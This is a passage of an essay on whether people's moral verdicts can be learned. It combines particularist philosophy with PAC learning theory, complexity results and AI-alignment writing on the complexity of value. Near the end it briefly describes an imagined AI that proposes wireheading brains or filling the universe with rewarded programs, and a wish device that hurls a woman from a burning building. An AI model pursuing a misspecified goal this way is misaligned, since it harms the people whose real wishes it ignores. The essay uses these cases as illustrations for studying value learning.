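In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, answered the charge that his view leaves no way to learn moral concepts. According to the charge, we acquire these concepts from instances, so the instances must resemble one another in ways that only a believer in principles can accept. Dancy argues that this does not follow. As Tsu explains, Dancy draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin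 as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. On her theory, people who learn a concept latch on to properties of its typical members, which other members may lack. A learner could then apply the concept to new cases even though nothing unites the whole class.

This is a good objection to the view that learners must find a feature that every instance has. It has much less force against a commonality in the weak sense of whatever enables projection. In the weighing plan, we can treat the act that has all ten favourable features and none of the unfavourable ones as the prototype. An act has a favourable balance exactly when it matches this prototype in at least 11 of the 20 features, which is true in 431,910 circumstances. No single feature is the same in all of them, and two of them can differ in as many as 18 features. But they are all close enough to the prototype, and a learner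 who knows that they have this in common can classify every new case. The account can also accommodate Rosch's response times, if people take longer over cases near the boundary.

Dancy may also have trouble relying on prototypes. They require similarity to come in degrees, and *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions whether his version of particularism can adequately explain that.

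Rosch's work suggests that people's competence with a term may be uneven. A child who knows robins and sparrows might not guess that a penguin is a bird until somebody tells her. If moral exceptions are often like this, people learn them one at a time, and learning one helps them little with the next. A planner's verdicts could then be easy to extend around typical cases of lying or stealing, but elsewhere have to be learned almost case by case. We would need experiments to find out how people actually extend their verdicts.

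Tsu takes another account of competence from the philosopher John Horty, who explains it in terms of defaults, which are generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the inference if we then hear that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot account for this, because flying is not common to all birds. If they allowed a commonality to have exceptions, they would be admitting that the class has no shape.

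But in the Tweety example, we already know that Tweety is a bird and infer something else about him, whereas someone learning a planner's verdicts has to work out whether an act belongs to the permitted class. Defaults can help with that too. For example, breaking a promise is wrong by default, but not if it saves a life, unless it also costs many more lives. Anyone who knows the defaults and which considerations defeat which has a rule for sorting acts, and that rule is a commonality in the weak sense.

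The main question is whether the list of possible defeaters is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge that it must be. They think that a person of practical wisdom can reliably acquire moral knowledge in a full range of new circumstances, and that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons and a finite number of other factors affect them in regular ways. Some critics respond that no one is that wise. Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, finds their argument unconvincing, and the encyclopedia associates him with the view that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. This seems the safer description of actual people. No one has shown that they would judge well in every possible circumstance, so the success people do have doesn't require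 a pattern that covers every circumstance.

### The part of a hyperplan that nobody has settled

A hyperplan covers every circumstance, including those too strange or complicated for anyone to have considered, but the argument from learning concerns only verdicts that people can learn to give. Suppose that one of the toy world's 20 features is whether a circumstance is familiar. Joe has learned to permit painless acts and forbid painful ones in all the familiar circumstances, and he has no view about the rest. He has then learned verdicts for 524,288 circumstances, half of the total.

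Gibbard's argument is consistent with Joe completing his plan either by extending the no-pain rule to the unfamiliar half or by tossing a coin for each entry there. Nearly all of the 2^524,288 ways to complete the plan resemble the coin-toss plan in the unfamiliar half. The argument from learning supports a pattern in the familiar half, where all the completions agree, but gives us no reason to expect one in the unfamiliar half.

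One could object that Joe's mind already settles the unfamiliar cases, because he would say *something* in any of them. His brain is a finite physical system, and a complete description of it and the laws it obeys would describe how he would react. One completion of his plan would then have a finite description, though perhaps a very long one. Yet Joe might not stand by these reactions. He might give different answers on different days, or give no answer because a circumstance is too complicated to take in. Even if his reactions were steady, it would not follow from Gibbard's argument that he must treat them as his plan.

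Richard Holton proposed a version of particularism which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a principle explains each moral truth, but that no finite set of principles explains all of them. A hyperplan could be like this beyond the cases people have settled, even if everything its owner had learned to judge followed a few rules. This doesn't prevent anyone from predicting the verdicts Joe can already give, but it matters to anyone who hopes to learn his whole hyperplan, because his verdicts so far are compatible with too many hyperplans.

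### Could an outsider come to share the outlook?

Tsu's remaining challenge comes from McDowell, who agrees that people can apply moral terms to new cases but does not think this requires a factual pattern in the acts. The acts may be united by how people respond to them. McDowell quotes with approval a passage in which Stanley Cavell says that competence depends on sharing interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous or similar to what. Tsu's example is an elderly man in colourful costume who dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why the term applies.

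Jackson, Pettit and Smith anticipated this view and called it "restricted particularism". They grant that it gives morality a factual shape, because facts about how people respond are facts too. They object that people who argue about morality compare the acts themselves, not the reactions to them. López de Sa answers with David Lewis's theory that something is good if "we" would be disposed to value it on appropriate reflection, where "we" means the speaker and people relevantly like her. Participants in a conversation normally presuppose that they are alike in this way, and López de Sa thinks this is enough to make factual similarities between acts relevant. It is enough to ensure that the participants respond alike to the same act, but they could still all respond one way to one act and another way to a similar act, if they all shared the dispositions of the coin-toss plan.

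It makes little difference to a learner whether we locate the pattern in the acts or in the responses, provided she knows whose responses she is studying. If a particular planner approves of certain acts because of her humour and affections, then being the kind of act she would approve of is a property of those acts, and someone who understood her well enough could predict which acts would have it. The foreigner fails because he has noted the costumes and dancing, which do not matter in themselves. He may need to consider what the performance means to the parents.

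Cullity and Holton understand the usual particularist claim to be that no finite disjunction of *our* descriptive concepts matches any evaluative concept. They find it hard to see how anyone could show that matching descriptive concepts are impossible, and they read the argument as relying only on the fact that we don't have them. If so, the argument poses no obstacle in principle to a learner that can build the new concepts it needs from factual inputs. McDowell's defenders could say that a learner who built the right concept would simply have acquired the evaluative one. They might be right, but the learner would still have learned to apply the concept to new cases.

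Children seem to do something like this when they learn what counts as filial piety from a finite number of stories, examples and corrections. The outlook that McDowell describes is therefore learnable, at least by humans. But children don't need moral examples to feel pain, shame or affection, or to sense what other people feel. Capacities like these make some groupings of acts natural to them long before anyone teaches them a moral word. A learner without these capacities would have to work out their effects from the verdicts and the accompanying facts, and children's success doesn't show that it could.

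Sharing an outlook can also mean more than predicting verdicts. An anthropologist may learn to tell which acts a community regards as sacrilege without feeling any horror at them. If McDowell's outlook includes being moved as insiders are, she does not share it, though she can classify new cases much as they do. Learning a verdict property requires only this ability to classify. But she, like the insiders, had human feelings to draw on, and a learner without them would probably need many more examples to rule out groupings that would never have occurred to the anthropologist.

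## How many examples would a learner need?

A learner who lacks human feelings would need extra examples to make up for them, and in simple cases we can use learning theory to work out how many. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) gave this branch of computer science its present form, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio 2025) surveys later results. In Valiant's framework, a learner sees cases drawn at random, each with the right verdict attached, and then settles on a rule. She may never see some rare circumstances, and an unlucky sample could mislead her about common ones. She therefore picks an error rate ε that she can tolerate and a risk δ of exceeding it. She succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, her rule is wrong about no more than a fraction ε of new cases drawn in the same way. Such a rule is called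 "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

The learner's hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules she is willing to consider. Her sample complexity is the number of examples she needs to reach ε and δ.

### Ruling out the bad rules

Suppose that some rule in H fits the planner's verdicts perfectly, and that the learner adopts any rule that agrees with every example she has seen. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that even one of them survives all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

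m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm.

We can apply the formula to the toy world of 20 yes/no features, with ε and δ both set at 0.05. Let H contain every rule that is a single conjunction, such as "no pain and no broken promise". A conjunction can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ of them, about 3.5 billion. The formula gives 500 examples. These are enough because any particular bad rule has only about seven chances in a trillion of surviving all 500, so the chance that any of the 3.5 billion rules is bad and survives is under 3 per cent.

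The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |H|, so doubling the number of rules adds just 14. Improving accuracy takes many more, since halving ε doubles the number of examples. Cutting the risk of failure from one in 20 to one in 1,000 adds only about 80.

Servedio describes a simple procedure, due to Valiant, for learning conjunctions. The learner starts with all 40 possible requirements (each feature present, each feature absent) and strikes out any that a permitted act violates. If the planner follows the no-pain plan, the first permitted act removes 20 requirements and leaves "no pain" along with 19 accidental ones, such as "raining". If all circumstances are equally likely, each further permitted act has a one-half chance of removing each remaining accidental requirement. After ten permitted acts, the learner has exactly the right rule about 96% of the time. Roughly half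 of all acts are permitted, so this takes about 20 verdicts. The figure of 500 is higher because it covers every conjunction and any distribution of circumstances, including those in which informative cases are rare.

### What each disjunct costs

Gibbard's argument guarantees only a disjunction, so we should let the learner consider rules that join several conjunctions with "or", known in computer science as disjunctive normal form (DNF) formulas. There are at most 3²⁰⁰ such rules with up to ten disjuncts, for which the sample-size formula gives about 4,450 examples. With up to 1,000 disjuncts, it gives about 440,000. Each additional disjunct therefore adds about 440 examples.

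These numbers are sufficient, and a cleverer learner might need fewer examples, but there is a limit to how few she could need. Suppose that only 1,000 of the toy world's circumstances ever arise, all equally often. Any pattern of verdicts on them fits a rule with at most 1,000 disjuncts, since each permitted circumstance can have its own disjunct. The verdicts she has seen then give her no information about the others, and for some patterns she will do no better than guess. She would have to see 900 of the 1,000 circumstances before her expected error fell to 5 per cent, which takes about 2,300 random draws because many draws repeat. So the worst case for 1,000 disjuncts lies between a few thousand examples and 440,000, and both figures rise with the number of disjuncts.

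For the coin-toss plan, H has to contain every possible list of verdicts. The formula then gives 14.5 million examples, about 14 times the number of circumstances, so it is useless here. It is easier to calculate the number needed directly. The learner is right about every circumstance she has seen and about half of the rest, so her expected error falls to 5 per cent only when she has memorised the verdicts for 90 per cent of the circumstances, or 943,718 of them. If circumstances arrive at random, this takes about 2.4 million draws.

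"No free lunch" theorems show that if all possible patterns are equally likely, every learning method does equally well on average at cases it has not seen. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with weather forecasts. Three days that can each be sunny or rainy give eight possible histories. Any forecasting method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last, so its average error rate is one half. To do better, a forecaster must treat some histories as more likely than others, just as a learner of verdicts must favour some hyperplans.

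Counting the rules in H does not work if H is infinite, as it is when a planner can give considerations any numbers as weights. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, can be used instead. It is the size of the largest set of cases that a class shatters. A class shatters a set of cases if, for every way of assigning verdicts to them, some rule in the class agrees with all the verdicts. Straight lines on a page, for example, can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but no four points in all 16, so their VC dimension is three. The class of rules that weigh 20 features has a VC dimension of 21.

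The best possible sample complexity is proportional to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε, a result Stenseke credits to Steve Hanneke's 2016 work. A class is learnable under every pattern of frequencies exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Rules with up to *s* disjuncts can shatter any *s* circumstances, so their VC dimension is at least *s*. Gibbard's premises don't limit the number of disjuncts, so if there are infinitely many circumstances, the VC dimension is infinite and no sample size is large enough for every case.

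A learner can succeed in this framework and still make many mistakes. An error of 5 per cent in the toy world could mean wrong verdicts in 52,000 circumstances. If ten of a planner's 1,000 disjuncts cover nearly everything that happens, a learner could meet the target while knowing nothing about the other 990.

### Short descriptions

The number of disjuncts is only one measure of how complicated a rule is. A more general measure is description length, the number of bits in the rule's shortest description in a fixed language. Suppose that the language is settled before any examples arrive, and that no complete description is the beginning of another. The learner adopts the shortest rule that fits her examples. If the planner's rule has a description of L bits, it is enough that

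m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The derivation is the same as before, except that each rule gets its own share of the risk δ. A rule with a description of L bits gets δ/2^L, and the shares add up to no more than δ. With ε = 0.05, each additional bit requires about 14 more examples, so a rule of 1,000 bits requires about 13,900. The learner does not have to know L in advance.

When disjunctions are unlimited, there is still no single number of examples that is enough for every plan. But for any plan with a finite description, some number is enough, and the learner will reach it if she keeps going. She may have no way of telling whether she has reached it.

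In a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces something is called its Kolmogorov complexity. The coin-toss plan almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, while a very short program can produce the no-pain plan. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of everything it is given, so real learners can only approximate an ideal learner who always finds the shortest rule.

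Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language, just as the choice of basic words decides whether green or grue has the shorter definition. But switching languages adds at most the length of a translator between them, whatever the program describes, because the translator can always be put at the front of the program. Suppose that a learner's inputs describe nerves and tissue, and that it takes 10,000 bits to define pain in those terms. The definition could add nearly 140,000 examples to the number she needs, but it would add them only once, even if pain appeared in a thousand clauses of the plan.

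But the translator can be arbitrarily long. A language could have a single short word for the coin-toss plan, and a learner who favoured short descriptions in that language would pick up the plan almost at once. A learner who already knows that the plan is either a particular list of a million verdicts or its exact reverse needs only one example. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how long the plan's description is for the particular learner. People who share a planner's feelings and interests may get their head start from having short mental descriptions of the plan.

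### Long disjunctions that are easy to learn

A rule can have a huge number of disjuncts and still be learnable from very few examples. One such rule is the plan of permitting the act when an even number of features are present, which mathematicians call a parity function. It permits the act in half of all circumstances, and none of its 524,288 disjuncts can merge with another, because no two of them differ in only one feature. If the learner treats the plan as an arbitrary disjunction of that length, the formula gives 230 million examples. But if her hypothesis class consists of the 2²⁰ rules of the form "permit the act when an even number of *these* features are present", one for each set of features, about 340 examples are enough.

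Finding the right rule is easy too. Servedio explains that each verdict gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The equation has one unknown per feature, which records whether that feature matters. The learner can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations. If all circumstances are equally likely, 30 verdicts determine all 20 unknowns more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

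Human verdicts don't look much like parity, since most small changes to a case don't change the verdict. The weighing plan, with its 167,960 disjuncts, is more realistic. If the learner considers rules on which each feature counts for the act, counts against it or doesn't count, there are 3²⁰ possibilities, and 500 examples are enough, as they are for a single conjunction. If the weights can be any numbers, there are still fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ different plans, and about 5,600 examples are enough. A learner can find suitable weights efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities. The length of Gibbard's disjunction is therefore a poor guide to how hard a plan is to learn.

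Parity also shows that success can depend on the learning method. Modern AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a rule, each in whichever direction reduces its errors. This works well when a partly correct rule does better than a guess. With parity, a rule that uses only 19 of the 20 relevant features is right exactly half the time, so nothing indicates that it is close. The difficulty for gradient descent grows steeply with the number of features, although Gaussian elimination solves parity easily. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) proves that DNF formulas in general are also hard for gradient descent.

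No practical method appears able to learn some plans, even though they have short descriptions. Suppose a planner generates her list with a cipher and a secret 128-bit key, so that it looks like a series of coin tosses. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible lists, so about 1,800 verdicts are enough in principle to pick out one that is nearly right. But the learner would have to find a key that fits those verdicts, which a good cipher is designed to make infeasible. Valiant made this point in his original paper. Cryptographers believe that there are families of "pseudo-random" functions that are quick to compute with the key but that no efficient method can tell apart from random lists without it. Servedio notes that no efficient learner could learn these functions, even if she could choose which cases to ask about. The cryptographers' belief depends on the assumption that some functions are easy to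 compute but hard to reverse.

So a plan can have a short description and need few examples, yet be infeasible to learn. We therefore need to consider computation separately.

### When finding the rule is the hard part

With three disjuncts, about 1,400 examples are enough, but there are around 4 × 10²⁸ rules to search. Servedio presents a proof that no efficient method can always find a suitable rule with three disjuncts if NP ≠ RP. Roughly, this assumption means that some puzzles whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly, even using random choices. One such puzzle is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The proof turns any network into a set of examples, with a permitted case for each point and a forbidden case for each link. A rule with three disjuncts fits these examples exactly when three colours are enough for the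 network. An efficient learner could therefore be used to solve the colouring puzzle quickly, which contradicts the assumption.

This applies only to a learner who must state her rule as three disjuncts. Any rule with three disjuncts is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses such as "dry or no pain or nobody watching", each with at most three parts. There are 9,920 such clauses in the toy world. The learner can start with all of them and strike out any that a permitted act violates, just as with simple conjunctions. The computation is fast, but the larger class of rules raises the number of examples that is enough to guarantee success from about 1,400 to about 138,000. Since she only has to predict verdicts, it doesn't matter that her rule looks nothing like the planner's.

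The trick becomes impractical as the number of disjuncts grows. For longer disjunctions, the fastest general method in Servedio's survey takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of features. There is also evidence that no efficient method exists, whatever form the learner's rule takes, but all of it rests on unproved assumptions. In *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz use an assumption about random K-SAT formulas. A K-SAT formula is a list of conditions on yes/no variables, each requiring at least one of K things to be true. When the conditions are random and numerous, they almost always conflict. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume that no efficient algorithm can recognise most of these conflicts without sometimes wrongly rejecting a formula that can be satisfied. If that is right, no efficient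 learner can handle all disjunctions once the number of disjuncts grows faster than the logarithm of the number of features.

*On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) cites two other assumptions from which researchers have derived similar results. One is that very simple procedures can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random. The other is that parity rules are hard to learn when each example involves only a few features and some answers are wrong.

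Other results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Servedio reports that, under this hypothesis, a learner who states her rule as a disjunction needs at least slightly more time than counts as efficient. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, derived a similar limit for formulas built from "and" and "or" without "not". Both results used a randomised version of the hypothesis, which also covers algorithms that make random choices. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026) describes it, scales roughly as exp(n/√log n). UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the algorithm is deterministic, so it refutes the randomised version too. These limits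 on learning might still be true, but the arguments for them no longer work.

The refutation does not directly affect the random K-SAT assumption. The new algorithm handles formulas of any fixed K, but it is not "efficient" in the sense used here because it is still far slower than polynomial time. A month earlier, *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) had defended a stronger form of the assumption, arguing that refuting it would be a breakthrough in SAT algorithms. That seems weaker evidence now that a different kind of breakthrough has followed so quickly.

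Even if every surviving assumption is true, we should be careful about applying these results to morality. They concern how learning time grows with the number of features, and they show that no efficient method works for *all* long disjunctions under *all* patterns of frequencies. The disjunction behind a particular person's verdicts could still be easy to learn, since some very long disjunctions are, including the weighing plan.

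A learner who can ask questions is also much better off than one who has to wait for examples. Suppose she has one permitted case and one forbidden case that differ in many features. If she asks about a case halfway between them and keeps halving the remaining difference, she needs at most five questions to find a feature that affects the verdict. If features can only count in an act's favour, she can recover whole disjuncts by a method that Servedio traces to Valiant and Dana Angluin. She takes a permitted case that her current rule misses and asks of each feature whether the act would still be permitted without it, dropping the feature if so. After at most 20 questions, the remaining features form one complete disjunct. Children and philosophers ask such "what if" questions all the time. Under a true coin-toss plan, the questions would be useless, because each answer would settle only the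 case she asked about.

### Are human values unlearnable?

Stenseke applies the theory to ethics. He asks how many labelled examples of courage a machine would need before it could recognise courageous acts it had not seen, and answers with the formulas for finite classes and for VC dimension. He does not estimate the size or the VC dimension of the class that contains courage, so the formulas give no actual number. His main conclusion is that the real problem is the assumptions a learner must make to generalise at all. He thinks these assumptions need a moral justification, and that relying on them presupposes answers to the questions we wanted the machine to answer.

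Stenseke is right that a learner must make assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, but those assumptions need not specify the answer in advance. The class of conjunctions includes both a rule that permits only painless acts and a rule that permits only painful ones, and the learner can use the verdicts to choose between them. The assumption that the 20 features include everything that matters is more serious, because a learner whose inputs omit pain may never find the no-pain plan. Both kinds of assumption can be tested with a small number of fresh verdicts. A rule that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 59 fresh verdicts right in a row. Passing this test would show that the learner can predict the planner's verdicts, but not that the planner is right, and Stenseke's demand for a moral justification is stronger on that second point.

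Stenseke also argues that many moral theories are infeasible to *apply*. He compares them to choosing the best salad from a bar with 30 ingredients when the taste depends on the combination. There are over a billion possible salads, and tasting one per second would take 34 years. Hera's plan to maximise pleasure can be stated in one sentence, but working out which act satisfies it might be infeasible in the same way. This is a real obstacle to following some hyperplans, but less of an obstacle to predicting people, because whatever produces a person's verdicts has to work within the limits of a brain. Stenseke suggests that human moral thinking is subject to such limits. But a rule that is quick to apply can still be infeasible to learn, as the planner with the secret key shows, so these limits don't prove that human verdicts are learnable.

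In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) suggests that human values may be unlearnable. He says that because they are contradictory, there may be no efficient way to learn them from a reasonable number of examples, and that the problem could be NP-complete or harder. He gives no derivation.

A hyperplan is consistent by definition, so the contradictions must be in the verdicts that people actually give. If no rule fits all the verdicts, a learner can at best find a rule nearly as good as the best one available. A sample of 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples guarantees this. In the toy world, about 20,500 examples are enough to come within five percentage points of the best conjunction, compared with 500 when some conjunction fits perfectly. The increase is large, but it hardly makes the verdicts unlearnable. The number of examples is probably not the obstacle in richer worlds either. Servedio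 points out that a polynomial number is enough even for the class of all rules that polynomial-size circuits can compute. If people reach verdicts by something like such a rule, the difficulty must be computational.

Contradictions can make the computation much harder, and Yampolskiy could make a stronger case here than he does. Servedio reports that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find a weighing rule with even 51 per cent accuracy, even when some weighing rule fits 99 per cent of the examples. This result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. However, it covers the worst case, in which the exceptions are chosen to mislead the learner as much as possible. If people's mistakes are random, there are efficient methods for learning weighing rules. Random mistakes are a bigger problem for learning parity, because one wrong verdict can spoil the system of equations, and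 nobody knows an efficient method that works when a fixed share of verdicts are wrong at random.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that because people want many things as means to other things, a learner who knows some of their values can infer others. For example, someone who doesn't want to catch flu has a reason to value being vaccinated against it. The paper argues that this structure extends even to unprecedented catastrophes, which nobody has had a chance to react to. If a plan's 1,000 disjuncts all follow from ten basic aims and facts about what leads to what, a learner who knows the facts has only the ten aims to find, and could need far fewer examples. But she does have to know the facts, and the structure doesn't help her find basic aims such as Greta's interest in counting blades of grass, which nobody could have inferred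 from anything else about Greta.

### Learning from choices and comparisons

The calculations so far assume that someone tells the learner whether each act is okay. Often she can only learn from what people choose, or from which of two options they prefer.

The formula for finite classes also applies to comparisons if we treat each pair of acts as a case and "the first is better" as the verdict. If each of the 20 features counts for an act, against it or not at all, and the planner ranks acts by the balance, then about 500 consistent comparisons are enough to predict 95 per cent of the planner's further comparisons. But a ranking doesn't settle which acts are *okay*. One planner might permit only acts with a strongly favourable balance, while another with the same ranking permits anything that isn't clearly bad. A learner could not tell them apart from comparisons alone, however many she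 had. She also needs direct verdicts to locate the cut-off, but once she has the ranking exactly right, about 120 are enough, because there are at most 22 places where the cut-off could fall.

Choices are even less informative, because a planner who permits what she did may also permit several of the things she didn't do. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work backwards from an expert's choices to a reward function, a score for each action in each situation that would make those choices the best ones. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so recent work tries to find the whole set that fits. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli 2024) shows that a learner with only a fixed collection of past behaviour cannot in general learn this set, even from unlimited data. The data never show what would follow from actions that nobody in them took, and whether a reward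 function fits can depend on that. The paper instead defines two sets that the learner can learn efficiently, one that contains every reward function that might fit and one that contains only those that certainly do.

As Lazzati and colleagues point out, a learner can always fit the data with a reward function that gives 0 to whatever the expert did and −1 to everything else. This function only restates the expert's past actions, so a learner who settled for it could not predict what the expert would do in a situation missing from the data.

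## How complex are the values that human plans express?

Learning a rule with 95 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent confidence takes at most about 14 examples per bit, so a rule of 10,000 bits takes at most about 139,000 examples and a rule of a million bits about 14 million. Nobody has measured the length of the rule behind any real person's verdicts, but some writers on AI safety have argued for years that it must be long. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose essays on the subject go back to 2007 and who presented the idea to an academic audience in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

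### No simple and non-meta solution

The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, from the forum that Yudkowsky founded, says that human values have "high Kolmogorov complexity". Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, makes the more careful claim that there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". On this view, if programmers had to settle an AI's goals in advance and it could learn nothing more from people afterwards, any goal they could state briefly would lead it to do things that nobody would find acceptable.

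The word "non-meta" matters a great deal for learnability. In the discussion below the article, its author explains that in a meta solution, the programmers give the AI a way of finding out what is good instead of stating it themselves. The AI might learn from labelled examples and ask about ambiguous cases, or it might model what people want and act on that. Such a procedure could be short and still yield an enormous list of verdicts. "Permit whatever Hera would permit" is five words long, yet it covers every circumstance that Hera's plan covers. The information comes from Hera, so whoever follows the instruction must be able to consult her. Likewise, "look it up in the file" is a short procedure for following the coin-toss plan, but it requires a long file.

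So the complexity of value gives us no reason to think values are unlearnable. Arbital treats it as a reason why an AI would have to learn them, but warns that nobody yet knows a simple procedure for inferring people's true values from observations of them.

The thesis also implies, more worryingly for a learner, that values may have no common core. Arbital contrasts them with the discovery of facts. Human brains evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, but people later used them to work out general relativity, apparently because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, are useful for both tasks. If values instead consist of many independent parts, examples of one part carry no information about the others, as with jadeite and nephrite.

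### Frankena's list

The main evidence for the thesis is a list, from the philosopher William Frankena's book *Ethics*, of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. Its 18 entries include life and consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

The list could be shortened if people valued some entries only as means to others. Arbital tests this by looking for better means. A little more freedom often makes a person happier, so a weak agent that cared only about happiness might well promote freedom. A powerful one would have more effective options, such as creating a vast number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who finds that outcome terrible must value something besides happiness. Hera would welcome the brains, so the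 test doesn't show that she values anything else, but it suggests that most people's lists are longer than hers.

In English, the list is still short. Frankena's wording runs to about 600 characters, or under 5,000 bits. By the formula, a learner who already understood all the words would need fewer than 70,000 examples. Much of the difficulty is in learning what the words mean. Arbital illustrates this with an imagined attempt to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" means. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Its teachers explain that relationships should be real, not hallucinated, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. At each stage, it needs a fact about what people want that it couldn't have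 derived from the earlier answers.

Arbital uses 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, as an illustrative length for a full definition of worthwhile happiness. If that were right, about 111,000 examples would be enough for a learner to apply the definition with 95 per cent accuracy. No learner could count on identifying the definition exactly from fewer than 8,000 yes/no verdicts, because each verdict supplies at most one bit. A computer could easily process this many examples, though a teacher would struggle to provide them by hand.

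A learner also has to work out how the entries combine, and the number of examples needed depends heavily on how they do. Suppose the learner can already measure how far an act promotes each of the 18 goods. If the planner gives each good a fixed weight, and ten bits record each weight, about 2,600 examples are enough to learn all the weights. If each pair of goods also needs a number, for example because friendship matters more when there is trust, the learner needs about 24,000 examples. If every combination of goods needs its own number, there are 262,144 combinations and the learner needs 36 million examples. The philosophers who believe in shapelessness expect something like the last case, but Frankena's list is compatible with all three.

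Arbital also argues that no clever principle will compress these values into something short. Only about one in 10²⁴ of all possible 1,000-byte strings has a description of 990 bytes, and far fewer have one of ten bytes. So we should expect attempts to compress these values to fail, as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure seems to have failed.

But the statistic applies to strings picked at random, and it has the same weakness as the observation that most hyperplans in the toy world resemble the coin-toss plan. Almost no random string is compressible, but English text compresses easily because the process that produces it is far from random. The processes that shape human values, such as evolution, upbringing and argument, are not random either. The record of failed reductions is better evidence, but it counts mainly against very short principles, because nobody would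 have noticed a principle that took 50 pages to state.

### A ceiling on complexity

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who asks a wish-granting device to get his mother away from the centre of a burning building. The device throws her out of the building. He also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, but did not say so. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, because the brain is finite, but that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

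Values can be complex without being unboundedly complex. A million-bit rule is complex, but it can be learned from 14 million examples. Gibbard's argument also allows for values with no finite description. If there are infinitely many situations, there are more possible hyperplans than finite descriptions, so most hyperplans can't be finitely described, and no number of examples is enough to learn them. A finite planner's dispositions, however, must have a finite description.

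A ceiling can be estimated from the genome. Human DNA contains about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, or 6.2 billion bits. If genes alone fixed a person's verdicts, and the learner could work out which verdicts those genes produced, the formula would give about 86 billion examples. Someone who heard one verdict per second would need 2,700 years to collect them. The inherited contribution to values must be far smaller than 6.2 billion bits, because the same DNA also specifies the rest of the body.

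However, the genome limits only the complexity of what people inherit, and people learn their views about promises, property and filial piety from language, upbringing and experience. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and even one bit for each would give a ceiling 16,000 times as high as the genome's. These ceilings show that the complexity of a person's values is finite, but not whether it is closer to a thousand bits or a trillion.

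Both ceilings also include information that the learner may already have. Any two people share nearly all their DNA, and neighbours share a good deal of culture. A learner needs examples only for the part of the description that she couldn't have supplied herself, which is one reason children can manage with so few.

Human values might still have a short description in one sense. Arbital considers a program with only 100 internal states that re-runs the evolution of intelligent life billions of times and picks out a species rather like us. If such a program existed, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values would be low. But the program would be useless in practice because it would need an absurd amount of computing power, and it would also create and discard billions of populations of thinking beings. Arbital therefore states the thesis in terms of methods that people could acceptably use.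 The plan with the secret key was a similar case.

### The many hyperplans that fit one person

Joe has dispositions about only a finite number of circumstances, but his hyperplan has to cover every circumstance. So even an exact measure of the complexity of his dispositions would not be a measure of the complexity of his hyperplan.

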